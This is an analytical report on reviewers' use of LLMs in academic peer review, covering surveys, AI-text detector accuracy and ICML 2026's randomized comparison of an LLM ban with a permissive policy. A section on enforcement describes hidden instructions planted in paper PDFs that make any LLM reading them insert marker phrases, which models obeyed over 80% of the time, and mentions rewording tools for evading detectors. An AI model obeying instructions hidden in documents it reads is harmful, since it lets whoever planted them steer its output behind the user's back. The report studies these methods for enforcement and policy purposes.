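The exposition result may not last. Most of the 2024 papers were probably still largely written by their authors, so clear writing may have been a sign of careful research. As LLMs make polished prose easier to produce, a model or an editor will be able to infer less from it about the research.

The other studies loosely fit the same pattern. AAAI's respondents gave the AI reviews their biggest advantage on finding technical errors, and some complained that the system struggled to tell serious problems from minor ones. The CMU study seems to point the other way, because its scientists rated the AI criticisms as more significant than the human ones. But they were rating whether each criticism mattered to the paper, and a model can be good at finding such criticisms while being poor at judging whether the paper matters to its field.

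### Experiments without results yet

Two experiments at 2026 conferences could fill some of these gaps. Neither had published results by early December.

NeurIPS planned to randomly assign volunteer reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper they reviewed: no LLM, a built-in LLM that they could use as they liked, or the same kind of LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. Because the same person would review under different conditions, differences in how strict or careful reviewers are should largely cancel out. The conference also planned to log every exchange with the model. The logs could be used to check, for example, whether reviewers ask the model to assess a paper before they have formed their own opinion.

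The experiment could establish whether reviewers with an LLM write reports that area chairs find more useful, and whether guidance makes a difference. It may underestimate the benefit if reviewers in the unassisted group secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 80% of reviewers use the LLM when NeurIPS provides it, and 22.5% of the unassisted group use one secretly, matching the share who admitted to breaking ICML's ban. If both kinds of use help equally, the measured difference will be 57.5% of the true effect of using an LLM. The participants also had to volunteer, and authors had to agree to include their papers, so the results may not apply to those who most object to AI.

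The other study took place at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing, which offered authors AI-generated feedback. UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes an anonymous survey to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of reports written by AI tools. The results could help a conference choose between tools, and authors are well placed to notice when a review misreads their paper. But authors also have an interest in rejecting correct criticism.

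Neither experiment will show whether a conference accepted the right papers. To test that, organizers could warn the volunteers that some papers might be tests, add papers with known flaws to each randomized group, and count how many of the flawed papers the area chairs recommended for acceptance.

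## What reviewers and editors say they do, and what they want

Secret chatbot use could make the results of the NeurIPS experiment harder to interpret. In surveys from 2024 to 2026, the share of reviewers who had used AI at all ranged from 12% to 53%.

Four surveys asked reviewers about AI in some detail. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, announced its results in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) covers the physical sciences. Academics led the other two. Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues surveyed medical journal reviewers in *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), after presenting early results at the Peer Review Congress. Bogner and Verdecchia published their survey of software engineering researchers in June 2026.

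### How many reviewers use AI

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it asked | Had used AI in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | 1,645 researchers worldwide, May and June 2025 | "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" | 53% |
| IOP Publishing | 348 physical scientists, 2025 | Whether they had "ever used any AI tools" to support their reviewing | 32% |
| Ng and colleagues | 1,058 medical reviewers, April to June 2025 | Which chatbots they had used "specifically for purposes relating to peer review" | 30% |
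| Bogner and Verdecchia | 120 software engineering reviewers, 2026 | In what capacity they used LLMs when reviewing | 42% |

Frontiers' 53% presumably counts everyone who didn't answer "never", and its white paper says regular use "remains limited". Use also varied widely by region. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), 77% of researchers in China had used AI in review, compared with about two-thirds in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. The figure was 61% for early-career researchers and 45% for senior ones. The "87% adoption" that Frontiers' announcement gives for early-career researchers covers AI tools in their work generally, not just in review.

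Accounts of the Frontiers survey also differ on how fast use is growing. The white paper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential*, says that 24% of reviewers "have increased their AI use in the past year", which includes people who already used AI. NISO, a US standards body, instead writes that only 24% of researchers had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use more than doubled in a year. The white paper's numbers rule out NISO's figure. Anyone who started within the past year must have increased their use, so at most 24% of reviewers were new users, and at least 29% (53% minus 24%) must have been using AI a year earlier.

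The medical survey has a different weakness. Ng and colleagues emailed 72,851 authors of recent medical papers, and 66,679 of the emails arrived. Only 1,260 people replied, a response rate of 1.9%. If AI users were more or less willing to reply than other reviewers, the result could be far off. Suppose users were *k* times as likely to reply as non-users. If *o* is the share of users among those who replied, the true share is

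*o* / (*o* + *k*(1 − *o*)).

If chatbot users were half as likely to reply as non-users, an observed share (*o*) of 29.7% would imply a true share of 46%, and if they were twice as likely, 17%. The error could go either way, because users might find the topic more interesting or might prefer not to discuss it.

### What they use it for

IOP Publishing's survey gives the clearest breakdown, because it published the number of people who chose each answer. Respondents could choose more than one.

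| Use | People | Share of the 113 users | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 | 65% | 21% |
| Digesting or summarizing the article | 46 | 41% | 13% |
| Translating a review into English | 30 | 27% | 9% |
| Turning a simple review or bullet points into a longer one | 15 | 13% | 4% |
| Uploading part of an article and asking for a review | 6 | 5% | 2% |
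| Uploading the full article and asking for a review | 6 | 5% | 2% |

Reports of this survey give very different figures for reviewers who upload whole papers. Six people, 5% of the AI users and just under 2% of everyone who answered, said they had uploaded a full article and asked for a report. But in *How is AI used in peer review?* (2025), Feetham-Walker, who manages reviewer relations at IOP Publishing, writes that 13% upload entire manuscripts to have them summarized. The 13% are the 46 people who chose "digest or summarize", an answer that doesn't specify how much of the paper they uploaded. In its own discussion of the results, the publisher more cautiously writes that they upload manuscripts "either in part or in their entirety". So at least six respondents had uploaded a whole paper, and the true number could be several times that. For confidentiality, the summaries matter more than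 the AI-written reports, because many more people ask for them.

Software engineering reviewers described similar habits. Of Bogner and Verdecchia's 120 reviewers, 39 used an LLM to improve the presentation of their reviews and 22 to make them politer. Eleven had it summarize the paper, four asked for a list of key issues, and one had it draft a full review to refine by hand. Medical reviewers reported more substantial help. About 27% had used a chatbot at least rarely to give authors feedback, and 11% did so often or always.

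The most common use of AI in the Frontiers survey was writing reports (59%), followed by summarizing findings (29%) and flagging misconduct (28%). The 59% must be a share of the reviewers who used AI, since only 53% did, so about 31% of all reviewers used it to write reports. "Report writing" could mean anything from fixing commas to generating the whole report, so the figure doesn't show how many reviews were AI-generated.

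### What reviewers want

In IOP Publishing's 2025 survey, 41% of respondents expected generative AI to have a positive impact on peer review, 37% a negative one, and 22% a neutral one or none. In 2024, 29% were positive and 36% neutral, but the publisher warns that the two samples differ and that the 2025 one was much smaller. Women were more negative than men (41% against 35%), and junior researchers were more positive than senior ones (48% against 34%). The medical reviewers were more hopeful, with 54% expecting a positive impact and 28% a negative one, although 80% also agreed that the limits of chatbots could lead to biased evaluations.

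Few surveys included a direct question about a ban. In Bogner and Verdecchia's, 34% of reviewers agreed that their field should completely forbid LLMs in reviewing, while 52% disagreed. Half wanted the field to explore how best to use them. Support for punishment was much higher, with 81 of the 120 respondents (68%) in favor of banning authors and reviewers who use LLMs unethically. The survey didn't define "unethically", which probably made it easier to agree.

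Official AI reviews divide people more evenly. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, asked participants in ICLR 2025, "Should conferences provide official, LLM-generated reviews to supplement human expert reviews?" Of the 2,346 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The survey went to everyone involved in the conference, though some accounts describe the respondents as reviewers, and 13% of them had recently been authors but not reviewers. Area chairs were only about three points more supportive. The survey ran from August 26 to September 7, 2025, before most researchers had seen an official AI review.

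Nearly a year later, 54% of respondents to the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues supported a pilot of labelled AI reviews. Opinion may have softened, but we can't tell by comparing this survey with Rao and colleagues' because the questions were different. Kim and colleagues asked about a trial, offered an opt-in version for authors and let people say they were unsure. Only 22% wanted AI reviews for every submission, half the support Rao and colleagues found for a less specific proposal.

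Support for AI falls quickly as it takes over more of the judgement. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* asked researchers which tasks they would be comfortable with editors and reviewers using AI for. Of roughly 158 people, 77% accepted plagiarism checks and 63% accepted help with finding reviewers. Only 27% accepted AI help in drafting reviews under human oversight, and 4% (six people) accepted full AI reviews with recommendations. One in ten objected to any use.

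Many respondents also want guidance on what is allowed. Among the medical reviewers, 61% were interested in training on using AI in review, and 70% said their institution offered none. Frontiers has pressed hardest for clear guidance. In *Now is the time for AI in peer review*, Vicario (2026) argues that publishers can't reasonably use AI to detect fraud and then forbid reviewers to use similar tools. She wants shared rules on disclosure, accountability and data security, and would leave judgements of novelty and rigor to people. Vicario is Frontiers' director of research integrity, and the company has a commercial interest in wider acceptance because it runs its own AI tool for quality checks. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 53% or 30%, but the higher number makes it sound more urgent.

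The tools have also improved a great deal since reviewers gave these opinions. Feetham-Walker attributed some of the enthusiasm to a misunderstanding, saying that consumer chatbots could not "yet" do logical and technical analysis. Current models find most of the errors that researchers plant in trial reports, so a reviewer who held that view in 2025 might answer differently now. That reviewer might also be more worried, since people are more tempted to hand the job to a model that can do it.

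### What editors say

Very few surveys have asked editors, although they choose the reviewers and decide what to do with a suspicious report. The largest is *Attitudes and perceptions of biomedical journal editors in chief* (Ng, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025). Ng and colleagues emailed 3,381 editors-in-chief at the five largest publishers in July and August 2024, and 510 responded, about 17% of those the emails reached.

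Of the editors who answered the question, 84% had never used a chatbot as editors, and 51% thought they were unlikely to in future. More doubted (41%) than agreed (34%) that chatbots could speed up peer review by assigning reviewers and handling messages. But 80% saw a risk of biased decisions. Half said their journal or publisher had a policy on AI in publishing, and another 29% didn't know whether it had one.

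The results give little detail about how editors use AI. When Ng and colleagues asked how often editors used chatbots at each step of publishing, 81 answered and 429 skipped the question. Most of the 429 probably had nothing to report, but the researchers also suggest that some may have been reluctant to disclose their use.

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* (Biondi-Zoccai, Lauretti and colleagues, 2025) reports survey responses from 59 editors-in-chief of medical journals, a response rate of 19%. Of their journals, 49% already used AI tools. This is compatible with the 84%, because a journal can run software that its editor never uses. Of the journals using AI, 76% used it to detect plagiarism and 35% to verify data. Bias was again the most common worry, at 71%.

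Surveys of editors outside medicine are even scarcer. Hosier and Cantwell-Jurkovic (2024) surveyed editors of leading library science journals, and ALPSP's *How is AI reshaping peer review?* (February 2026) invited editors and others to take part in a new survey. Of the 160 area chairs in the ICML 2026 conference survey, 47% had used an LLM, but they are machine learning researchers and answered two years after the biomedical editors. Nobody has published a large recent survey of journal editors across fields. One editor who commented on Vicario's article complained that editors may not use AI even to check formatting and references, while publishers and authors may. The existing surveys don't show how many editors share that frustration.

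### What the text of reviews shows

Researchers can also estimate LLM use from the text of reviews. The first large estimate, by Liang and colleagues in 2024, used a statistical method that measures LLM use across a whole collection of reviews without labeling individual ones. They concluded that LLMs could have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four computer science conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, in reviews whose writers reported less confidence.

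*The AI Review Lottery* ran a detector, GPTZero, on every ICLR review from 2018 to 2024. It flagged 4,887 of the 28,028 reviews for 2024, or 17.4%, and 831 of the 58,662 reviews for earlier years, or 1.4%. Almost all of the earlier ones were probably false alarms, because reviewers for the 2023 conference had finished before ChatGPT existed. Subtracting that false-alarm rate leaves about 16% for 2024. The jump from 2023 to 2024 is hard to explain by anything other than ChatGPT.

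Baumann and colleagues reported that a detector made by Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. The earlier figure of 16% covers AI-assisted reviews of any kind, so the rise to 21% understates the change.

Data from outside computing are rare, but Scalene quotes an analysis by Lamar Pierce in April 2026 of reviews at *Organization Science*, a management journal. The analysis, which also used the Pangram detector, found some AI-generated text in nearly 40% of the reviews. The fastest-growing group scored between 30% and 70% AI text, and a smaller but growing group scored above 70%. The typical AI-assisted review at this journal therefore seems to mix human and AI writing. Detectors can mistake polished human writing for a model's, so some of those reviewers may have written every argument themselves.

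### Why the estimates differ

Timing explains some of the spread. IOP Publishing compares its 32% with the 12% Wiley found in a 2024 survey, and suggests that use grew quickly in between. But timing can't explain the gap between Frontiers' 53% and Ng and colleagues' 30%, since both surveys took place in spring 2025.

Some of that gap comes from who answered. More than half of the medical reviewers were senior researchers and nearly three-quarters worked in the Americas or Europe, and both surveys found lower use in those groups. The results are closer when similar regions are compared. In the Americas, 24% of medical reviewers had used a chatbot, compared with Frontiers' 31% in North America. The wording probably mattered too, because Frontiers asked about "AI tools", which could include a grammar checker, while Ng and colleagues asked about named chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

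Surveys and text analysis also count different things. A survey that asks whether people have "ever" used AI counts reviewers, while a detector counts reviews. Suppose 1,000 reviewers write four reviews each, and half of them use an LLM to write one of the four. A survey they all answered truthfully would find that 50% had used an LLM, and a perfect detector would find AI text in 12.5% of the reviews. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the report alone would count as an AI user in the survey, but the report would contain no AI text to detect.

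This makes the high detector figures harder to reconcile with what reviewers admit. Only six of IOP Publishing's 348 respondents had ever uploaded a full paper and asked for a report, yet a detector labelled a fifth of ICLR 2026's reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR differs from physics journals and allowed reviewers to write with LLMs, but reluctance to admit AI use probably explains part of the gap. Many journals forbid uploading manuscripts, and even an anonymous respondent may not want to say they did it. Bogner and Verdecchia's survey answers also suggest under-reporting. One respondent in 120 admitted to having an LLM draft a review, while 20 listed AI-generated reviews among the most common faults in other people's reviewing. One careless reviewer can annoy several colleagues, so the two numbers needn't match, but Bogner and Verdecchia think real use is more frequent and more questionable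 than their respondents reported.

The most reliable way to measure reviewers' reluctance to admit using AI would be to survey a group of them anonymously and run an AI detector on the same group's reviews. Comparing the totals would show roughly how much AI use goes unreported, without identifying anyone.

### Using AI on other people's papers

In IOP Publishing's survey, 57% of respondents would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored, and 42% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to augment the report. Feetham-Walker sees a contradiction, which she calls a "trust gap", because a third of the same researchers use AI when they review.

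The published figures don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The 32% who had used AI and the 57% who object to AI-written reviews add up to 89%, so the two groups could be entirely separate. Some overlap is likely, and IOP Publishing could measure it by checking how the 113 users answered the question about AI-written reviews. Even people in both groups may be consistent, because most users had polished reviews they wrote themselves, and very few respondents said they had used AI to write one.

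Where people do hold a double standard, their reasons are understandable. Reviewers know what they asked the chatbot and whether they checked the answer, but the author sees only the finished report and has to guess. One IOP Publishing respondent added that authors who want an AI's opinion can easily get one themselves, and submit to a journal because they want a researcher's.

People also tend to trust their own work more than other people's, with or without AI. Among Bogner and Verdecchia's 120 respondents, 103 rated the reviews they wrote as high or very high in quality, but only 29 said the same of the reviews they received. Since the same people write and receive reviews, they can't all be right. People who think most reviewers are less careful than they are will naturally expect those reviewers to be less careful with a chatbot too.

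Authors may object less once they have read an AI review of their own paper, since participants in the AAAI pilot that Biswas and colleagues ran rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on most criteria. But the 57% were picturing a chatbot-written report presented as a human expert's, not an extra review labelled as AI.

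## What a ban achieved at ICML 2026

A ban does little for authors who don't want chatbot-written reviews if reviewers ignore it. The best evidence on whether reviewers obey a ban, and what changes if they do, comes from ICML 2026. The chairs ran a ban alongside a looser rule, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one or the other, and later surveyed reviewers anonymously about what they had done.

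### Two policies at one conference

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers that led the chairs to change this rule. In the second, 74 of 500 people answered. In their role as reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some LLM help. Across the surveys, about 40% said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them. The chairs concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field, so they wrote two policies.

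The conservative policy kept the ban, while the permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish their reviews. In its examples, ICML forbade asking the LLM for a summary, and suggested that reviewers write down their summary, criticisms and verdict outside the LLM before using it to polish the text.

Authors could require the ban or allow either policy. Those who required it had to accept it themselves if they also reviewed. Authors required the ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%), although the survey had suggested about half. Among the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either.

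The ban applied to 63% of reviewers. The chairs never assigned it to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy, though 486 reviewers invited late by area chairs had to follow it. Nearly everyone under the ban had therefore agreed to it, which makes ICML 2026 a favorable test of whether reviewers obey a ban.

### What random assignment showed

Kim and colleagues report two randomized comparisons. In the first, the chairs took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy and moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban, leaving the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

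Kim and colleagues selected reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group, so differences between papers couldn't affect the result.

| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy | Reviews of the same paper: permissive minus ban |
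|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Only review length differed clearly in both comparisons, by 5.5% to 7%. Area chairs' ratings slightly favored the permissive policy in the first comparison but not the second, and adjusting for length halved that advantage from 0.08 to 0.04. Agarwal and colleagues call the near-zero effect on scores and decisions "quite surprising". It was also a relief, because they had planned to correct for any advantage from either policy.

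Reviewers who used LLMs believed the benefits were much larger. In the survey, 76.2% of them said the LLM had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said it had saved them time. The experiment doesn't support the belief that reviews improved, at least as judged by area chairs who read them. The LLMs may well have saved time, but nobody measured how long reviewers took.

### The policy's effect and the LLM's effect

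The experiment compared a ban on LLM use with a permissive policy. Of the 732 survey respondents who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM, while 8.5% of those under the permissive policy reported not using one. If using an LLM changes a reviewer's scores, comparing the two groups will show only part of that change.

The first comparison dilutes the effect further, because papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were under the ban. At the conference's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, the 15,191 papers would have had about 58,000 reviews. Reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM wrote roughly 34,000 of them, or about six in ten. However, Kim and colleagues found that results differed little with the share of such reviewers on a paper.

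The second comparison allows a rough correction:

effect of using an LLM = effect of the policy / difference in LLM use between the groups.

The policy's estimated effect on scores was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). The estimated difference in LLM use between the two groups depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomized group through the Pangram detector, which classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy as human-written, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, a difference of 69 points.

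| Difference in use | Estimated effect of an LLM on a reviewer's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 points (detector) | 0.016 | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| 69 points (survey) | 0.003 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

With the detector's figure, the experiment can't rule out that LLMs move scores by half a point in either direction, but with the survey's, it rules out anything much above a tenth. Papers' average scores typically varied by about 0.7 points, so half a point could decide whether a paper was accepted, while a tenth rarely would. Both intervals are consistent with the inflation that *The AI Review Lottery* found at ICLR, which was 0.14 points on a scale up to 10, or about 0.08 on ICML's scale up to 6.

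The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The policy affected scores only by changing LLM use. This would fail if, for example, reviewers who feared getting caught also read papers more carefully.
- Nobody used an LLM because of the ban who would otherwise have gone without one.
- The difference in use is exact. The detector's 12.8 points come from samples of 500, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 19. At 7, the interval on the effect would stretch to about a point either way.
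- The result applies only to reviewers whose behavior the policy changed. It doesn't cover people who would use an LLM under any rule, and they may be the heaviest users.

The survey probably overstates how much the ban reduced LLM use. It covers everyone under the permissive policy, including those who chose it because they wanted to use an LLM, while the randomized reviewers had no strong preference. People may also be reluctant to admit that they broke a rule, even anonymously, and the organizers had excluded the reviewers they caught.

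The detector probably understates LLM use, because it misses reviewers who consulted an LLM but wrote the review themselves. It also often misses careful polishing. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs polish old human reviews without changing their content, and Pangram classed 74.7% of the results as human-written. But such polishing can't account for most of the AI text at ICML, because Pangram flagged about half of the reviews even under the ban. The true difference probably lies between the two estimates, though nobody knows where.

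Even a precise estimate of zero effect would mainly apply to the uses that the permissive policy allowed, which are the least likely to change a verdict. Of the reviewers under that policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Brainstorming feedback or questions with the model was the most common, at 24.2%, while 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. These reviewers were too few, and their uses too varied, for the experiment to show the effect of fully delegating a review.

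Scores from AI-generated reviews often cluster in the middle, but papers' average scores were about as spread out under the permissive policy as under the ban, which gives some reassurance that LLM help didn't have this effect. The two policies could still have produced the same share of acceptances while favoring different papers, and the comparison can't show whether they did.

### Marked copies and penalties

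ICML enforced the ban by sending reviewers marked copies of the papers. Each PDF contained hidden instructions for any LLM that read it to include two phrases in its output. The organizers had picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. Software then searched the reviews for both phrases, and a person checked every match.

Roughly 53,000 reviews at ICML 2026 fell under the ban. A test for LLM use flagged 795 of them, or 1.5%, written by 506 people. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of even one false flag among all 53,000 at about 1 in 10,000. The chairs deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews, and deleted everything they had written.

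Reciprocal reviewers received the harshest penalty. The chairs caught 398 of them and desk-rejected the 497 submissions that depended on their reviewing, about 2% of all submissions. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and other papers needed a replacement reviewer.

The marks catch only reviewers who upload the file and paste in what the model writes. In the organizers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who had an LLM polish a draft wouldn't trigger the mark. About 10,900 main-track reviewers were under the ban. If the survey's 22.5% holds for those the chairs didn't catch, about 2,300 more reviewers used an LLM, and the chairs caught fewer than one in five of those who did.

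The same test flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, nearly twice the rate under the ban. The chairs took no action on the flagged reviews. The ban may have roughly halved the crudest kind of use, but part of the difference must come from who chose each policy.

### Was the sting fair?

Nihar Shah, the ICML integrity chair who led the effort, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without doing any work. NeurIPS later put hidden instructions in its own submissions, prompting the objections the article reports.

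Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. When he found hidden text in the first paper he reviewed, he assumed its authors had planted it to get a good review. He initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second one. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the paper, but a reviewer who never asks could reject an innocent author's work. Conferences that treat hidden instructions as misconduct by authors create this confusion when they use the same technique themselves.

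The computer scientist Ben Recht goes further in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), calling the whole exercise a farce in which the organizers built elaborate rules on a survey that 74 people answered and then went looking for cheats. He overstates its scale, at one point describing 800 rejected papers out of 33,000, when there were 497 out of 24,661. He also predicts that next year's reviewers will check for marks before they upload anything. The chairs themselves say the method isn't hard to get around and was public for almost the entire review period, but it still caught 506 people.

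The chairs' best defense is that these reviewers had agreed to the ban and could have asked for the other policy. That justifies penalizing them, but it is a weaker reason to reject a paper with several authors, since the others may have broken no rule and known nothing about the violation. Some survey respondents proposed banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for a few years. That would penalize the person who broke the rule, though it would matter less to someone who doesn't plan to submit again.

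### Why ICML did not rely on AI-text detectors

A conference could instead run every review through an AI-text detector. Detectors have improved a lot. In Saha and colleagues' test on 50,156 reviews, Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated ones and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews, which dated from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged 1%.

But a conference checks so many reviews that even a very low false alarm rate produces wrongful accusations. If reviewers wrote all 53,000 reviews covered by the ban themselves, the expected number of false accusations would be 53,000 times the false alarm rate.

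| False alarm rate per review | Where the figure comes from | Reviews wrongly flagged out of 53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Pangram's own estimate | 5 |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 53 |
| 0.6% | The highest rate compatible with no false alarms in 495 passages | about 320 |
| 1% | GPTZero on human-written reviews | 530 |

The numbers would be somewhat lower in practice, because some reviewers did use an LLM. The third row uses an audit by the research group Epoch AI, which *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, cites in Pangram's defense. No false alarms in 495 passages is a good result, but by the 3/*n* rule it can't rule out a rate of 0.6%. Even at Pangram's own 0.01%, the chance of at least one false accusation is

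1 − 0.9999^53,000,

or 99.5%. For the marked copies, the chance was about 0.01% for the whole conference.

A ban also makes the detector's "mixed" label matter, because a partly AI-written review breaks the rule too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that students submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were very rare when only the "AI" label counted, but Pangram raised many more when "mixed" counted as well. Kim and colleagues counted both labels when they found that only about half of the reviews under the ban looked human-written, so their figure is weak evidence that half of the reviewers cheated. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, because false alarms should affect both about equally.

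Detectors work worst under a policy that allows polishing. In a test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished human reviews as "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. If half of the 34,000 reviews under ICML's permissive policy were polished human work, Pangram would wrongly label about 530 of them as AI-generated. Polishing can also add points the reviewer didn't intend. When Saha and colleagues attached the manuscript or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, it often added new points, and Pangram flagged those reviews more often.

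The same weakness affects estimates of how common AI reviews are. When an LLM expanded a human reviewer's key points into a full review, Pangram labelled over 90% of the results "AI" rather than "mixed". Saha and colleagues therefore think the widely quoted figure of 21% fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 probably includes many reviews in which a person supplied the judgement.

Detector errors may also affect some reviewers more than others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Editing changed seven detectors' scores enough to matter in practice, even though the author and content stayed the same. Earlier research found that detectors flagged non-native English speakers more often, and these reviewers also gain the most from polishing.

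Dishonest reviewers can try to evade detection with software that rewords AI text to look human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this on research abstracts. Detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites after such rewording, while Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that an LLM had only lightly edited. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram did much better on reviews, labelling 92.8% of reworded AI reviews "AI" or "mixed". The tests used different texts, and possibly different rewording tools, so a conference would need to test a detector on its own reviews before punishing anyone.

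NeurIPS did penalize people on a detector's evidence in 2026, but for using AI to write papers, not reviews. Its track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, required authors to write the text largely themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track's chairs used the detector Pangram to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and requested evidence of the authors' own work, such as a version history, for another 123. A detector is safer on a paper than on a review, because a paper contains many more passages to test. A typical review in Saha and colleagues' data had only about 350 words. The NeurIPS chairs split each paper into passages of about 100 words and rejected it on its score alone only if Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text.

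### What reviewers wanted next

After the conference, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered Kim and colleagues' survey, fewer than one in ten of those eligible. They were probably more conscientious than average, since 41% of the reviewers who answered said they had a Gold award, which ICML gave to 25% of its reviewers. Adjusting for this barely changed the rate of admitted rule-breaking, which came to 23.3% under the ban and 35.9% under the permissive policy.

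No more than 6.7% of any group would forbid AI help with every reviewing task. Support was highest for the three uses that the permissive policy allowed and much lower for drafting reviews or judging originality and significance. Respondents answered on the assumption that reviewers would obey whatever policy the conference chose.

Respondents were less sure about official AI reviews. Of all respondents, 53.9% supported some kind of pilot, most of them only as an option for authors (31.7%), while 29.9% opposed any pilot and 16.1% weren't sure.

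Many also asked the conference for fewer papers per reviewer and papers closer to their expertise. Others wanted the conference to host a private LLM, limit it to approved tasks and log its use. That would protect confidentiality better than the permissive policy did, because Kim and colleagues often couldn't tell from people's answers whether the tools they had used met that policy's privacy rules.

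### Ban everything, or judge the review

Some survey respondents concluded that a conference whose reviewers break its rules should ban all LLM use. Others concluded that it should stop policing LLMs and judge the reviews instead.

The case for a total ban is that it is easier to check than a partial one. Under a ban, uploading the paper is itself a violation, so a marked phrase in the review proves it. Under the permissive policy, the same phrase shows only that the reviewer uploaded the paper, which is allowed. Saha and colleagues conclude that organizers can't enforce policies that allow only polishing, while a total ban at least spares them from telling polishing from drafting. But Pangram would still miss about three-quarters of carefully polished reviews.

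A total ban would also apply to people who never agreed to it. ICML's 22.5% came almost entirely from reviewers who had accepted the ban. Another third of reviewers had asked for the permissive policy. Pangram classed 29% of the reviews from those who got it as human-written, compared with 59% from reviewers who had asked for the ban and got it. If ICML had imposed the ban on everyone, more reviewers would probably have broken it.

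The argument for judging reviews by quality is that anyone can check them for invented sources or false claims about the paper without guessing who wrote them. Baumann and colleagues oppose AI-generated reviews but call ICML's two-policy rule "impossible to enforce".

Judging review quality is also hard at this scale. ICML's 1,728 area chairs would each have to assess more than 50 reviews, and they may reward length over usefulness. Among the ICML papers, an extra 1,000 characters of review was associated with a quality rating 0.20 points higher. In a 2022 NeurIPS experiment, evaluators gave better ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. An LLM can pad a review with no extra work from the reviewer. A rule about quality alone also wouldn't protect authors who didn't want an LLM to see their paper, because a reviewer can break confidentiality and still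 write an excellent review.

Neither conclusion follows from the rule-breaking alone. Some reviewers broke ICML's ban, but it did reduce LLM use, according to both the detector and the reviewers' own accounts. Loosening the rules didn't solve the compliance problem either. Peer review already depends on a promise of confidentiality that nobody can fully enforce. The chairs made this comparison when they admitted they couldn't check whether reviewers used private tools.

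For 2027, the chairs have chosen the permissive policy for every paper. They argue that it matches what survey respondents now want, and that clearer guidance with worked examples would help because many who broke the rules hadn't known what was allowed. The experiment suggests that the change will affect scores very little. It also suggests that keeping the ban for authors who wanted it would have done little harm to the reviews, and authors had asked for it on 29.4% of the 2026 papers.
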